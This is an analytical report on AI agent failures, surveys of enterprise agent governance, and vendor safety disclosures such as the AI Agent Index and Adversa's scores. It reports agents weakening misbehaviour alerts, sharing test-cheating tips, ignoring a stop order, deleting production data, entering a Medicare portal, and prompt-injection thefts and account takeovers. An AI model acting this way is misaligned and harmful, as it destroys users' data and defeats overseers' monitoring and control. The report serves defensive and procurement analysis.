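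In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, technology chief at the security company NormCyber, recommends recording every agent action at the system level, in a store the agent cannot alter, and checking results against that record. METR's catalogue supports this advice, because none of the 44 agents in it effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened an internal system for flagging misbehaviour (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

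### Which safeguards changed the outcome

Backups made the largest difference. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back because the agents had not destroyed every copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case that may have ended worse, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season that then could not air. A backup helps only if the agent cannot delete it with its credentials and staff can restore it quickly enough. PocketOS eventually recovered everything, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

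Delayed deletion would have spared them that. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website, the usual route for people, had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API, which the agent used, had no such delay. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups. The change also protects customers from careless people and faulty scripts, and it works regardless of which model the agent uses.

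Replit did not separate its test and live systems. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that gave access to both staging and live systems. A company can check for this problem by listing every credential on the machine where the agent runs, including those in old files and those not meant for the agent, and testing what each one can access.

Rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent may take in a given time, would not have protected PocketOS, because a single command caused all the damage. They work better against repeated actions. A limit might have protected the University of New Mexico's server, and a cap on email changes by Meta's support agent could have reduced the number of stolen accounts, although attackers who wanted one famous account would still have got it. Spending limits played no part in these incidents. They can stop an agent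 from repeating expensive calls, but they do not protect data, because deleting a database costs almost nothing.

Stop controls depend on somebody noticing in time. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, and the agent in the Medicare portal had finished weeks before OpenAI knew. A stop control is useful for longer failures, such as a support agent that hands over one account after another. It also has to work outside the conversation, by ending the agent's process and revoking its tokens. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

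Logs let people reconstruct what happened if the logs identify who acted. Railway received a valid token from PocketOS and treated the request like one from an engineer or an automatic build system. An agent with its own identity would have left a clearer record.

Someone also has to read the logs. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' break-ins and still did not catch them. He suggests companies judge their monitoring by whether it would catch such behaviour. They could test this by having a trial agent attempt a forbidden action and timing how long staff take to respond.

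### What it means to fail safely

An agent fails safely if it does the following four things when it cannot finish a task within its limits. The example is an invoice agent that sends an entry to the accounting system and gets no reply.

1. It stops. The agent makes no more entries and does not look for another credential or another route into the system.
2. It preserves the state of the work. The ledger, the unfinished batch and the logs stay as they are, because a second attempt could enter the invoice twice and a clean-up could destroy evidence.
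3. It reports truthfully. The message says which invoices the agent entered, which it did not, and that it does not know about the last one.
4. It hands over. A named clerk with authority to correct the ledger receives the report and can continue from that point.

By this standard, the agent at PocketOS should have stopped at the first step and reported that a credential did not match. The agent that went into the Medicare portal should have reported that the figure was not publicly available. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to do the opposite, and that after a mistake they often make matters worse by trying to fix it.

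Part of the reason may be that tests which count only completed tasks favour agents that rarely give up.

The harness can enforce much of this without relying on the model. It can end a run when a system denies access, save a copy of the data before each change, write the report from the log, and place the job in a person's queue. It is harder to decide which errors should end the run. An agent can usually retry after a timeout while reading a record, but not after a timeout during a payment. Stopping at every refusal would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, since many websites routinely block automated visitors. A company might start with a strict rule for systems that hold money or personal data and allow retries elsewhere.

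### Attacks outside the laboratory

The Instagram takeovers show that criminals and political groups already attack business agents. The attackers needed no technical skill beyond using a VPN, and they shared working instructions publicly. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that many more such attacks are likely as companies let chat agents handle account recovery. His forecast is supported by how easy the method is to carry out.

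Attackers also plant hostile instructions for agents to read, such as the malicious skills on ClawHub. It is unclear from these skills how often such attacks work. Thefts by hidden instructions are harder to document than the takeover of a famous account, because the victim may not notice them.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells data protection, so it benefits from a long list. Buyers could not judge how risky agents are even from a perfect list, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents carried out over the same period. A rising count may also reflect wider use, even if each agent fails no more often than before.

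Companies also disclose incidents selectively. OpenAI appears often here partly because it reviewed billions of past runs and published some of what it found. Companies that don't look for incidents have none to disclose, and a business that loses data through its own agent usually has reasons not to report it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

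Even OpenAI's disclosures have been incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a wiki site into a message board where they shared tips for cheating on tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The company has since published a framework for reporting incidents sooner.

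Incidents are hard to classify because their causes are often disputed. In the PocketOS deletion, Claude sent the command, Cursor failed to block it, and Railway carried it out without a delay, so the incident could count against any of the three, depending on whether incidents are classified by model, product or system. PocketOS also left the token where an agent could find it. Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, while Railway accepts part of the fault and has changed its API. In its *Railway API* entry, the AI Incident Database leaves the question open by writing that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data.

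Public records can also be wrong about basic facts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI-generated text, says the deletion led to permanent data loss. But Lemkin had written on 18 July, the day before the entry's date, that the rollback had worked.

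## What organisations report about their own agents

Companies may admit in anonymous surveys to failures they have kept quiet about, so surveys can cover ordinary deployments that public incident records miss. But security companies pay for most of these surveys, and headlines often merge three kinds of claim: beliefs about readiness (respondents' opinions of their company's defences), reported incidents (events that respondents say happened) and verified incidents (events that an investigator has confirmed from logs or other records).

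### Four surveys and their sponsors

1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and other credentials, surveyed technical staff at American companies. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports the results and includes the exact wording of several questions. Token Security, an identity security company, commissioned a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which announced it in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026).

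The networking and security company Cisco (2026) published a widely repeated figure on readiness when it launched its *State of AI Security 2026* report. The last of the four is the Ponemon Institute's annual Cost of a Data Breach study. IBM sponsors and analyses the study, and summarises it in *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The sample and date for the Token Security survey come from The Paypers' *82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments*.

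| Sponsor | Who answered | Period | What the answers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 1,000 full-time staff at US firms with at least 250 employees, half in IT or security and half developers or engineers | 26 May to 3 June 2026 | Practices, beliefs and reported incidents |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Beliefs and reported incidents |
| Cisco | Not given in the announcement | "The outset of 2025" | Beliefs |
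| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | Real breaches, with causes and controls as the organisations described them |

### Beliefs about readiness

Cisco reports that 83% of the organisations it surveyed planned to deploy agents and 29% felt ready to do so securely. The 29% figure appears in a 2026 publication but reflects opinion at the start of 2025. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* repeats it without that date.

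An earlier release, Cisco's *The Most AI-ready Companies Outpace Peers in the Race to Value* (2025), gives a similar result with a clearer method. It covers 8,000 senior IT and business leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees. Again, 83% planned to deploy agents, and 31% described themselves as fully equipped to control and secure them. The two releases may draw on the same research, but Cisco doesn't say so in its announcement.

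Neither figure measures security, because a leader who has studied the risks may feel less prepared than one who has not. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents to the Token Security survey claimed strong visibility of their agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they had not known about. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half of them gave both answers.

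*AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, another identity company, shows a similar mismatch. In its survey, 90% of executives were confident in their view of the company's AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted using such tools without approval. *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from the security company Darktrace, reports that 92% of security leaders were concerned about agents, but concern, like confidence, doesn't measure how often something went wrong.

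### Incidents that respondents report

Of the developers 1Password surveyed, 47% agreed that they had had "an AI agent take an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content". This is evidence that prompt injection, or something that looks like it, happens outside laboratories.

This figure counts people rather than attempts, so it is not an attack success rate. A developer whose agent misbehaved once in two years counts the same as one whose agent misbehaves every week. The statement sets no time limit or minimum harm, so even an unexpected edit in a test project qualifies. Some respondents may have mistaken an ordinary model error for an injection, and others may have missed a real injection because it was concealed.

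The same survey found that 27% of respondents, and 33% of developers who use agents, reported a security incident or breach from "overprivileged non-human identities". These are accounts and credentials made for software, and many belong to conventional programs, so a reported incident may not have involved an agent. Atwell prints the 33% beside the 47% in one graphic, and a reader could easily take both as harm done by agents.

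In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance says 61% reported data exposure. According to The Paypers, this is 61% of those who had an incident, or about 40% of everyone surveyed.

Other surveys ask about actual incidents together with close calls or suspected ones, so their figures don't show how many actual incidents occurred. Okta reports that 58% of executives had seen an AI-related security incident "or a close call". Security Boulevard's *AI Agents Are Now Biggest Threat to Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that half of the 200 security leaders in an earlier 1Password survey had experienced a "confirmed or suspected" incident caused by AI or agents.

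### Why IBM's figures do not give a deployer's risk

IBM's study looks closer to verified evidence because every organisation in it had a real breach, but Ponemon learned about causes and controls through interviews and estimated the costs instead of taking them from financial records. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), which examines the method in detail, notes that the researchers did not draw a statistical sample or test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part. The researchers themselves say the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

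The "one in four" breaches in IBM's headline are malicious ones in which the attacker used AI, for instance to impersonate someone with a deepfake. The relevant figure for a company deploying AI is the 21% of breached organisations that reported an incident involving their own AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. That figure covers chatbots and in-house models, not only agents.

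A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how many deployers suffer such a breach in a year:

risk to a deployer = share of deployers that suffer a breach × share of those breaches that target AI

IBM's study estimates only the second factor, the share of breaches that target AI. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents and a fifth of all breaches target AI. If 20 of the companies have a breach in a year, four have one that targets AI, a risk of 0.4%. If 200 have a breach, 40 have one that targets AI, a risk of 4%. IBM's figure is consistent with both cases because the study covered only companies that had a breach. The rise from 13% to 21% may reflect only wider use of AI.

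IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Only 40% of all breached organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If IBM defined these controls the same way for both figures, about half of the other breached organisations lacked them too, though some of those may have had no AI to protect. The remaining difference is consistent with access controls helping, but a company may also judge its controls more harshly after an AI-related breach.

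IBM lists compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins as one of the two most common causes, tied with cloud misconfigurations at 27%. This agrees with the penetration tests and supply-chain cases, in which attackers often got in through ordinary software around the model.

The closest large source of verified incidents is Verizon's annual study of security incidents. Computer Weekly reports that it covered 8,245 incidents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa between October 2024 and November 2025, of which 6,060 led to confirmed data leakage. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) leads with the finding that intruders most often got in through software flaws (31%). Its headline AI figure, that 45% of employees use unapproved AI tools, measures exposure rather than breaches caused by agents.

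### What government surveys add

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It covers 2,112 businesses of all sizes, interviewed between August and December 2025. The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains that the survey uses random sampling, and that surveys of large firms alone miss the small organisations that make up most of the business population.

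The survey found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools and another 10% were adopting or actively considering them. Of this combined group, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no such plans. Businesses that are only considering AI may not need such practices yet. But even if every business with these practices was already using AI, only about 35% of current users would have them.

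That result is close to what the vendors found. Emerging Europe reports that 32% of the breached organisations IBM studied had a finished AI governance policy, and Darktrace found that 37% of organisations had a formal AI policy. The questions and samples differ, but the similar figures make it more believable that most companies using AI lack settled rules for it.

The British figures also show how unusual the breaches in IBM's study are. In the UK, 43% of businesses identified a breach or attack in the past year, mostly phishing, and the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. The average breach in IBM's study cost $4.99 million. The incidents are so different that multiplying the UK's 43% by IBM's 21% would be meaningless.

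The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17% to 20% of U.S. businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. 1Password's much higher figure, that 89% of American companies at least allow agents, comes from a survey of only technical staff at firms with 250 or more employees.

These government figures cover AI in general and include no separate rate for agents. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, says the measurement of business AI use is still evolving.

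### How far the sponsors' interests matter

Each sponsor sells something that its findings make more attractive. Among 1Password's respondents, 47% asked for credentials that expire after each task and 52% asked for a central view of access. The company is building a product for managing such access. IBM warns about software identities that companies fail to secure, then advertises its data security products in the same article.

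A sponsor's commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions it asks, how broadly it defines an incident and which results it puts in the headline than to make the numbers false. A commercial sponsor may also ask about details that a government survey leaves out. Respondents' admissions about their own habits deserve more weight than their general opinions, because a developer has little reason to invent an unsafe practice and may have reason to conceal one.

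Respondents also do not always know the answers. The UK survey interviewed the person most responsible for cyber security at each business, and 22% did not know whether the business had any insurance against cyber attacks. Questions about what an agent can access are harder to answer than questions about insurance.

### How staff grant access

Despite these weaknesses, surveys are the main evidence of what employees do when they connect an agent. In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers gave agents persistent access, which stays in place after a task ends. According to another 1Password summary, 53% of technical employees give agents overly permissive access. Companies therefore often lack the short-lived, task-specific credentials that security guidance recommends.

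Old habits explain part of this. A quarter of all respondents wrote credentials directly into code, scripts or configuration files, and 23% shared them through Slack, email or similar tools. Most respondents also used safer methods, and 60% kept at least some credentials in a dedicated vault. But the same person often used both safe and unsafe methods, so buying a vault does not prove that a company's agents use it. Pressure to move quickly may contribute, since 65% of developers said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

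Seventy-one percent of respondents said that agents could access sensitive information such as customer records or personnel data. A support agent has to read customer records, so this access isn't a fault in itself. More worryingly, 41% reported agents accessing data without approval. Across the types of data in the survey, agents accessed roughly twice as much as companies allowed. Atwell concedes that such answers are best guesses, because companies have little visibility into what agents do.

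### Who approves agents and who keeps count

According to Emerging Europe, only 38% of the organisations in IBM's study had strict approval processes for deploying AI, down from 45% the year before, and 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%. Ponemon, which conducts the study, samples different organisations each year, so the declines do not prove that any company abandoned these controls.

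In 1Password's survey, 35% of respondents said their company managed agents under its existing system for employee and software accounts, and 21% said it had no formal approach. A company that approves an agent may still not know what it does later. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 46% of organisations secured the software identities in their AI workflows. Of those organisations, 36% monitored how the identities behaved, which means about 17% of the whole sample did both.

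Inventories of agents are also incomplete. A third of 1Password's IT and security respondents had no idea how many agents or other software identities their company used. Among all respondents, 71% reported gaps in knowing which agents were using credentials, as did half of those who called their company's approach "highly secure". Developers were more likely than IT and security staff to report gaps in how their company managed agents (67% versus 57%), perhaps because developers create many of the agents.

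### Who is held responsible

1Password also asked who at the company is "ultimately held accountable for the actions or behaviors of AI agents". No answer came close to a majority:

| Who is held accountable in practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Team or department leaders | 24% |
| The person using the agent | 19% |
| Company leaders | 17% |
| The security team | 13% |
| The agent itself | 5% |

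When asked who should be accountable, 65% chose somebody other than the person or group they had named. However, in a survey of 650 security chiefs by Cisco's subsidiary Splunk, nearly all said they were responsible for AI governance, according to Cisco's *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs Path to Digital Resilience* (2026). Both results can be true, because a company could have a clear owner for its AI policy but nobody who expects to answer for a wrong payment made by an agent.

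Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorised an agent's access should be responsible for its use, regardless of who typed the request. A manager who connects a shared agent to the personnel files, for example, would answer for what colleagues obtain through it. The proposal suits 1Password's business, because the company is building a product that records who authorised the access. It is also practical, because the person who grants access can narrow it before anything goes wrong.

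## What vendors publish about safety and testing

A manager who authorises an agent's access usually has to judge the product by what its vendor has published. The 2025 AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of this material and covers what was public about thirty agent products at the end of 2025.

### How the Index works

Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidate products. To qualify, a product had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, change things through tools, handle varied tasks and be usable without programming. It also needed either wide public interest or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI. The 30 that qualified are 13 enterprise workflow platforms, 12 chat agents and five browser agents. These criteria favour well-known products and exclude agents built for a single field, so the results may not hold for a specialised invoice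 agent.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from its price to the controls for stopping it and any outside testing. Each researcher filled in the same fields for every product, which made the entries easier to compare, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers read public documents in English and Mandarin and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. For platforms where customers build their own agents, they described the most capable agent a customer could easily set up.

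The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and they made substantive comments on four of the thirty products.

"None found" means the researchers found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that something does not exist. A vendor with "None found" under outside testing may have paid for thorough tests and kept the results private. The Index therefore measures what vendors publish, and a product with many empty fields could still be safe.

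### What the Index found

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, according to the final paper and the project's AI Agent Index home page. This figure supersedes the 198 given in an earlier University of Cambridge announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Both counts describe the end of 2025, which suggests that the researchers revised their coding, not that vendors removed documents.

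Eight of the fields for each product concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks considered, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the thirty products, 135 of these 240 fields are empty, and they make up more than half of all the empty fields.

| Type of product | Products | Safety fields | Empty | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
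| Enterprise workflow | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |

Enterprise platforms, which companies connect most deeply to their own systems, have the largest share of empty fields. The overall share of 56% slightly overstates the problem, because the incident field is empty for 22 products with no known incident, which may mean that none occurred. Without that field, 113 of 210 fields are empty, or 54%.

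The developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only nine products had documented sandboxing. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run on their own, including HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, did not.

The Index's most quoted result is that only four agents have their own system card, a developer's published report on how it tested a product and what it found. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count is generous, because a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini agent as having a dedicated card. The paper's sample entry for Claude Code cites the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both internal and outside testing. Claude Code was still the only product with information in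 all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the products operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those have published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Leon Staufer, who led the Index, told the University of Cambridge that developers share much more about what their agents can do than about safety. He called this "a weaker form of safety washing". Half of the products come with a general safety framework, but vendors have published internal safety results for only five. However, they report capability benchmarks for only nine, so many vendors publish few test results of any kind. These counts cannot show whether a vendor intends to mislead.

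### Why a model's system card does not cover the product

As noted earlier, a model's test results do not carry over to a different harness or set of tools. A model's system card reports tests in the developer's own set-up, which agent vendors and their customers are unlikely to use. Suppose two companies use the same model to answer customers. One lets it draft replies, while the other also lets it send them, search the web and keep notes between sessions. The system card is the same for both, but the second agent has more ways to leak data, and an attacker can plant a note that affects later customers.

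A system card can cover a whole product, including its tools and memory settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connectors to services such as Google Drive. According to Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, the card also states that OpenAI had turned off memory between sessions at launch. A buyer could conclude that an attacker could not then plant instructions in memory for later sessions.

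OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a model, not a finished agent. It reports results on topics including disallowed content, images, attempts to override the model's rules, prompt injection and health questions. These results are useful to a company choosing a model for an agent that handles its accounts, but they can't show whether the finished agent will ask for approval before it pays a supplier.

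Even a single model's results can depend on how it connects to its tools. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect injection score in OpenAI's connector test but scored 0.910 in the function-calling test, in which the model calls tools defined by a developer. NeuralTrust also points out that OpenAI relies heavily on safeguards that run on its own servers, so companies that build agents on the model have to supply equivalent controls themselves. NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in that advice, but the advice follows from where the safeguards run.

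It is often unclear who should write the product's card. HubSpot Breeze, for example, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the harness and templates, and the customer chooses the instructions, triggers and approvals. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and that its customers cannot inspect the model. Even if each party documents its own part accurately, there may be no test results for the assembled agent.

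### OpenAI and Salesforce compared

OpenAI develops models and sells agents built on them. Its card for GPT-6 Astra gives measured results, including the injection scores described earlier, and a dated list of changes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a mistake in the set-up. A week later, it added an appendix on dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. OpenAI also added injection results to the GPT-5.6 card after first publishing it, as TechRepublic reported in August, so a buyer who saved the original version would not have them.

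Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records. The AI Agent Index lists Salesforce's principles and guidelines for responsible AI and many certificates and attestations, including SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP High. A May 2026 Salesforce guide also lists model cards for the models Salesforce owns and help pages on testing agents, monitoring guardrails and controlling which model providers can receive data. Salesforce says it scores models on measures such as bias, privacy and truthfulness, and uses adversarial testing when a score falls below a set range.

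These documents help administrators configure Agentforce, but they mostly cover policies, controls and models, so they are less useful for judging how well a working agent resists attack. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* reports that nobody has published an independent attack test of the boundary within which Agentforce runs its actions.

Public descriptions of the product are also hard to reconcile. In *Salesforce*, an article for the German news site heise, Härtfelder writes that Salesforce's Trust Layer checks language models' responses for injection attempts. But Adversa AI reports that web forms, emails and tool results reach the agent without dedicated injection detection. Both could be right if the check covers only the model's output. Published test results would show how much protection the check provides.

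When IT Brew (2025) asked how Salesforce was prioritising privacy and safety, the company's representative pointed to tools that let customers control how agents use data. Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni recommended that customers do their own serious security evaluation.

OpenAI's disclosure is stronger on measured results, and Salesforce's is stronger on company controls and settings. Two companies can't represent the whole market, but the Index found the same division. Model developers published tests of dangerous capabilities and misuse, while enterprise platform vendors mostly treated safety as compliance and data security.

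The Index is out of date in other ways too. One of the four cards describes ChatGPT's agent mode, which no longer exists. Developers have also published evidence about specific products outside system cards, such as Anthropic's study of approvals in Claude Code and OpenAI's tests of the reviewing agent in Codex. These studies measure controls that customers use, but a buyer who looks only for system cards would miss them.

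### Adversa's scores for 100 agents

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) try to score each product's security rather than just count documents. All three work for Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents. In June 2026, they published scores for 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to business process agents.

Each agent has an attack surface score from 1 to 10 for how easily someone could compromise it, and a blast radius score from 1 to 10 for the damage that could follow. Its defence score, from 0 to 15, is the sum of five scores for input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring.

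Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that an automated AI pipeline gathers public documents and research on each product and scores the product's default settings. Further automated reviews check the scores against the evidence, and people examine the flagged results. Adversa did not attack the 100 products itself.

| Group | Attack surface | Defence score | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
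| Broad and well defended | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Narrow and well defended | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Broad and weakly defended | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
| Narrow and weakly defended | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* takes its headline from the first row. But 44% of the agents reached the defence threshold, including the 33% in the second row. Those agents missed the top group only because attackers have fewer ways to reach them, which most buyers would count as an advantage.

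The method can move an agent into the 11% because someone has found a flaw in it. A serious published flaw can add as many as two points to one of the ten factors in the attack surface score. If that factor is tool execution, which has a weight of 15%, the whole score can rise by 0.6. An agent with a defence score of 8 would join the 11% if its attack surface score rose this way from 4.9 to 5.5 and its defence score stayed the same.

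The defence score also depends heavily on publication. A control can earn three points only if outsiders can verify it, for example from open code or published research. It can earn at most two if the vendor provides only technical documentation, and at most one if the reviewers have to infer it from the product's design. A vendor that documents nothing can therefore score no more than five out of 15, below the threshold of seven. Adversa AI chose this rule to make vendors prove their claims, but it means a low score may reflect weak defences or only poor documentation.

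Neelou and colleagues report that public evidence supports 17% of the defence points they awarded. Neelou told Help Net Security that "independent verification" means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents, so the figure does not mean that an independent tester confirmed those defences. The defences behind the other 83% may still exist. The 17% may be too high for the market as a whole, because Adversa left out products with too little public security evidence to score.

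One result depends less on these scoring choices. In 98% of the agents, Neelou and colleagues found all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Adversa AI benefits commercially if buyers believe that most agents ship with weak defences, and its web page announcing the project includes an invitation to request a demo. Help Net Security called the team independent researchers. The contributors include staff of Cisco and CrowdStrike, which also sell security products, and people from NIST and the security non-profit OWASP. To its credit, Adversa has published its weights and formulas, so readers can recalculate the scores or apply the questions to another product.

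The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) scores models, MCP servers and agents from structured attack tests instead of documents. The Alliance requires organisations that run the tests to keep the raw results for audit and to disclose when they score their own products.

### Bounties, advisories, notices and certificates

Vendors also release information when someone finds a flaw, when something goes wrong and when they are audited, and customers learn something different from each.

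| Channel | What a customer can learn | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The vendor accepts reports and may pay for them | The flaws that researchers reported |
| Vulnerability identifier | A known flaw affects a particular product | Flaws that the vendor considers intended behaviour |
| Security advisory | Which versions have the flaw and what to do | Whether a similar attack would still work |
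| Incident notice | What happened in a real system | Events that the vendor missed or chose not to report |
| Compliance certificate | An auditor examined certain company controls | How the agent behaves under attack |

In the Index, 18 products had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting flaws, while five had published internal safety results. A bounty gives researchers a reason to look for flaws, but customers learn about their findings only if the vendor or the researcher publishes them.

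The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the vendors did not tell customers about a security flaw. The researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal keys and access tokens through the three companies' agents on GitHub. Anthropic paid a $100 bounty, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4, within the critical range.

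None of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Businesses use these identifiers to search automatically for vulnerable software. Without one, a business could easily keep running an older version of an agent without knowing about the flaw. Microsoft's practice varies, since it did publish some of the Copilot flaws described earlier.

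An incident notice can be more useful than a flaw report because it describes what an agent did in a real system. But the vendor has to detect the event first, and the notice has to reach someone who can act. Both steps caused delays in the Medicare breach. The Index found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight products.

Compliance certificates are much more common than safety results. Public material for 25 of the 30 products mentioned at least one compliance standard. A SOC 2 Type II report covers a company's security controls over six to twelve months. It can show that the vendor manages staff access properly, but it does not test whether a hidden instruction in an email can redirect the agent. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between vendors' certificates and their agents' defences when they excluded monitoring. This result depends on how they scored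 public documents, but it is consistent with what the certificates are designed to cover. AIUC-1, a newer standard written for AI agents, comes closer to testing those defences because it includes quarterly attack tests.

Vendors can also announce a test without publishing details a buyer could assess. HubSpot names the company that penetration-tested Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

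### Reasons for withholding detail, and the replies

Vendors have a good reason to withhold some details, because attackers can use a full penetration test report to choose which weaknesses to try. This reason is strongest for unfixed flaws and the exact wording of attacks that still work, and much weaker for the tester's name, the version tested, the number of attempts or the share that succeeded. Staufer and colleagues considered the same danger before they published the Index and decided that the benefits outweighed it, since they reported only information that was already public.

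Another argument is that customers configure enterprise agents differently, so one set of results would mislead many of them. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) makes the related point that, when customers can tailor a system, it is most effective for developers to assess the harms they can reasonably foresee. That is a sensible basis for testing, but a vendor could still publish results for the default settings and one typical configuration. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring both, because the two scores can differ by more than the average scores for whole classes of agents do.

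Some vendors also describe attacks on agents as "expected behavior" or a risk of the design, according to ThreatCluster. This is reasonable when an attack relies on a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions, which no patch removes. But customers then need a warning even more, because the limits they set on the agent may be their only reliable protection. A vendor that doesn't want to call the problem a vulnerability can still describe it prominently in the product's documentation.

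Attackers may have exploited a flaw in a hosted product before the vendor repaired it, so customers might still need to search their logs or replace credentials, as Cloudflare did after the Drift theft. A vendor can argue that customers need do nothing once the flaw is repaired, but that overlooks this earlier exposure.

Publishing can also hurt more open vendors, because buyers may misread a count of disclosed flaws, and Adversa's attack surface score penalises disclosed flaws. Staufer and colleagues expect openness to help responsible developers stand out, but they conclude that voluntary reporting has been insufficient and that governments may need to require it. The many empty fields in the Index suggest that the commercial benefit has so far been too small to persuade most vendors to publish.

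Vendors can compromise by giving the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Those customers can then check the scope of the tests, read about remaining weaknesses and ask about their own configuration, while the details stay private. This is a better response to the concern about helping attackers than complete secrecy, because customers still get the evidence.

Outside researchers cannot check confidential reports, and customers may be unable to compare findings or warn one another. A small company may lack the bargaining power to obtain a report or the staff to interpret it. A vendor could reduce these problems by publishing a short summary with the tester's name, the test dates, the product version, the tools and permissions covered, and the number of serious findings still open. Attackers would learn little from it, and buyers could tell whether the full report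 covers the product they plan to use.

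## What buyers can reasonably demand before granting access

Before giving an agent product access to its systems, a company can require evidence beyond what the vendor publishes. Some of that evidence is easy for the vendor to provide, and every customer should get it. Whether the vendor agrees to other terms depends on how much business the customer brings, and there are some assurances that no vendor can honestly give.

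### What any vendor should supply now

A competent vendor needs most of the items below to run its own product, so even a small customer can ask for them.

| Demand | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
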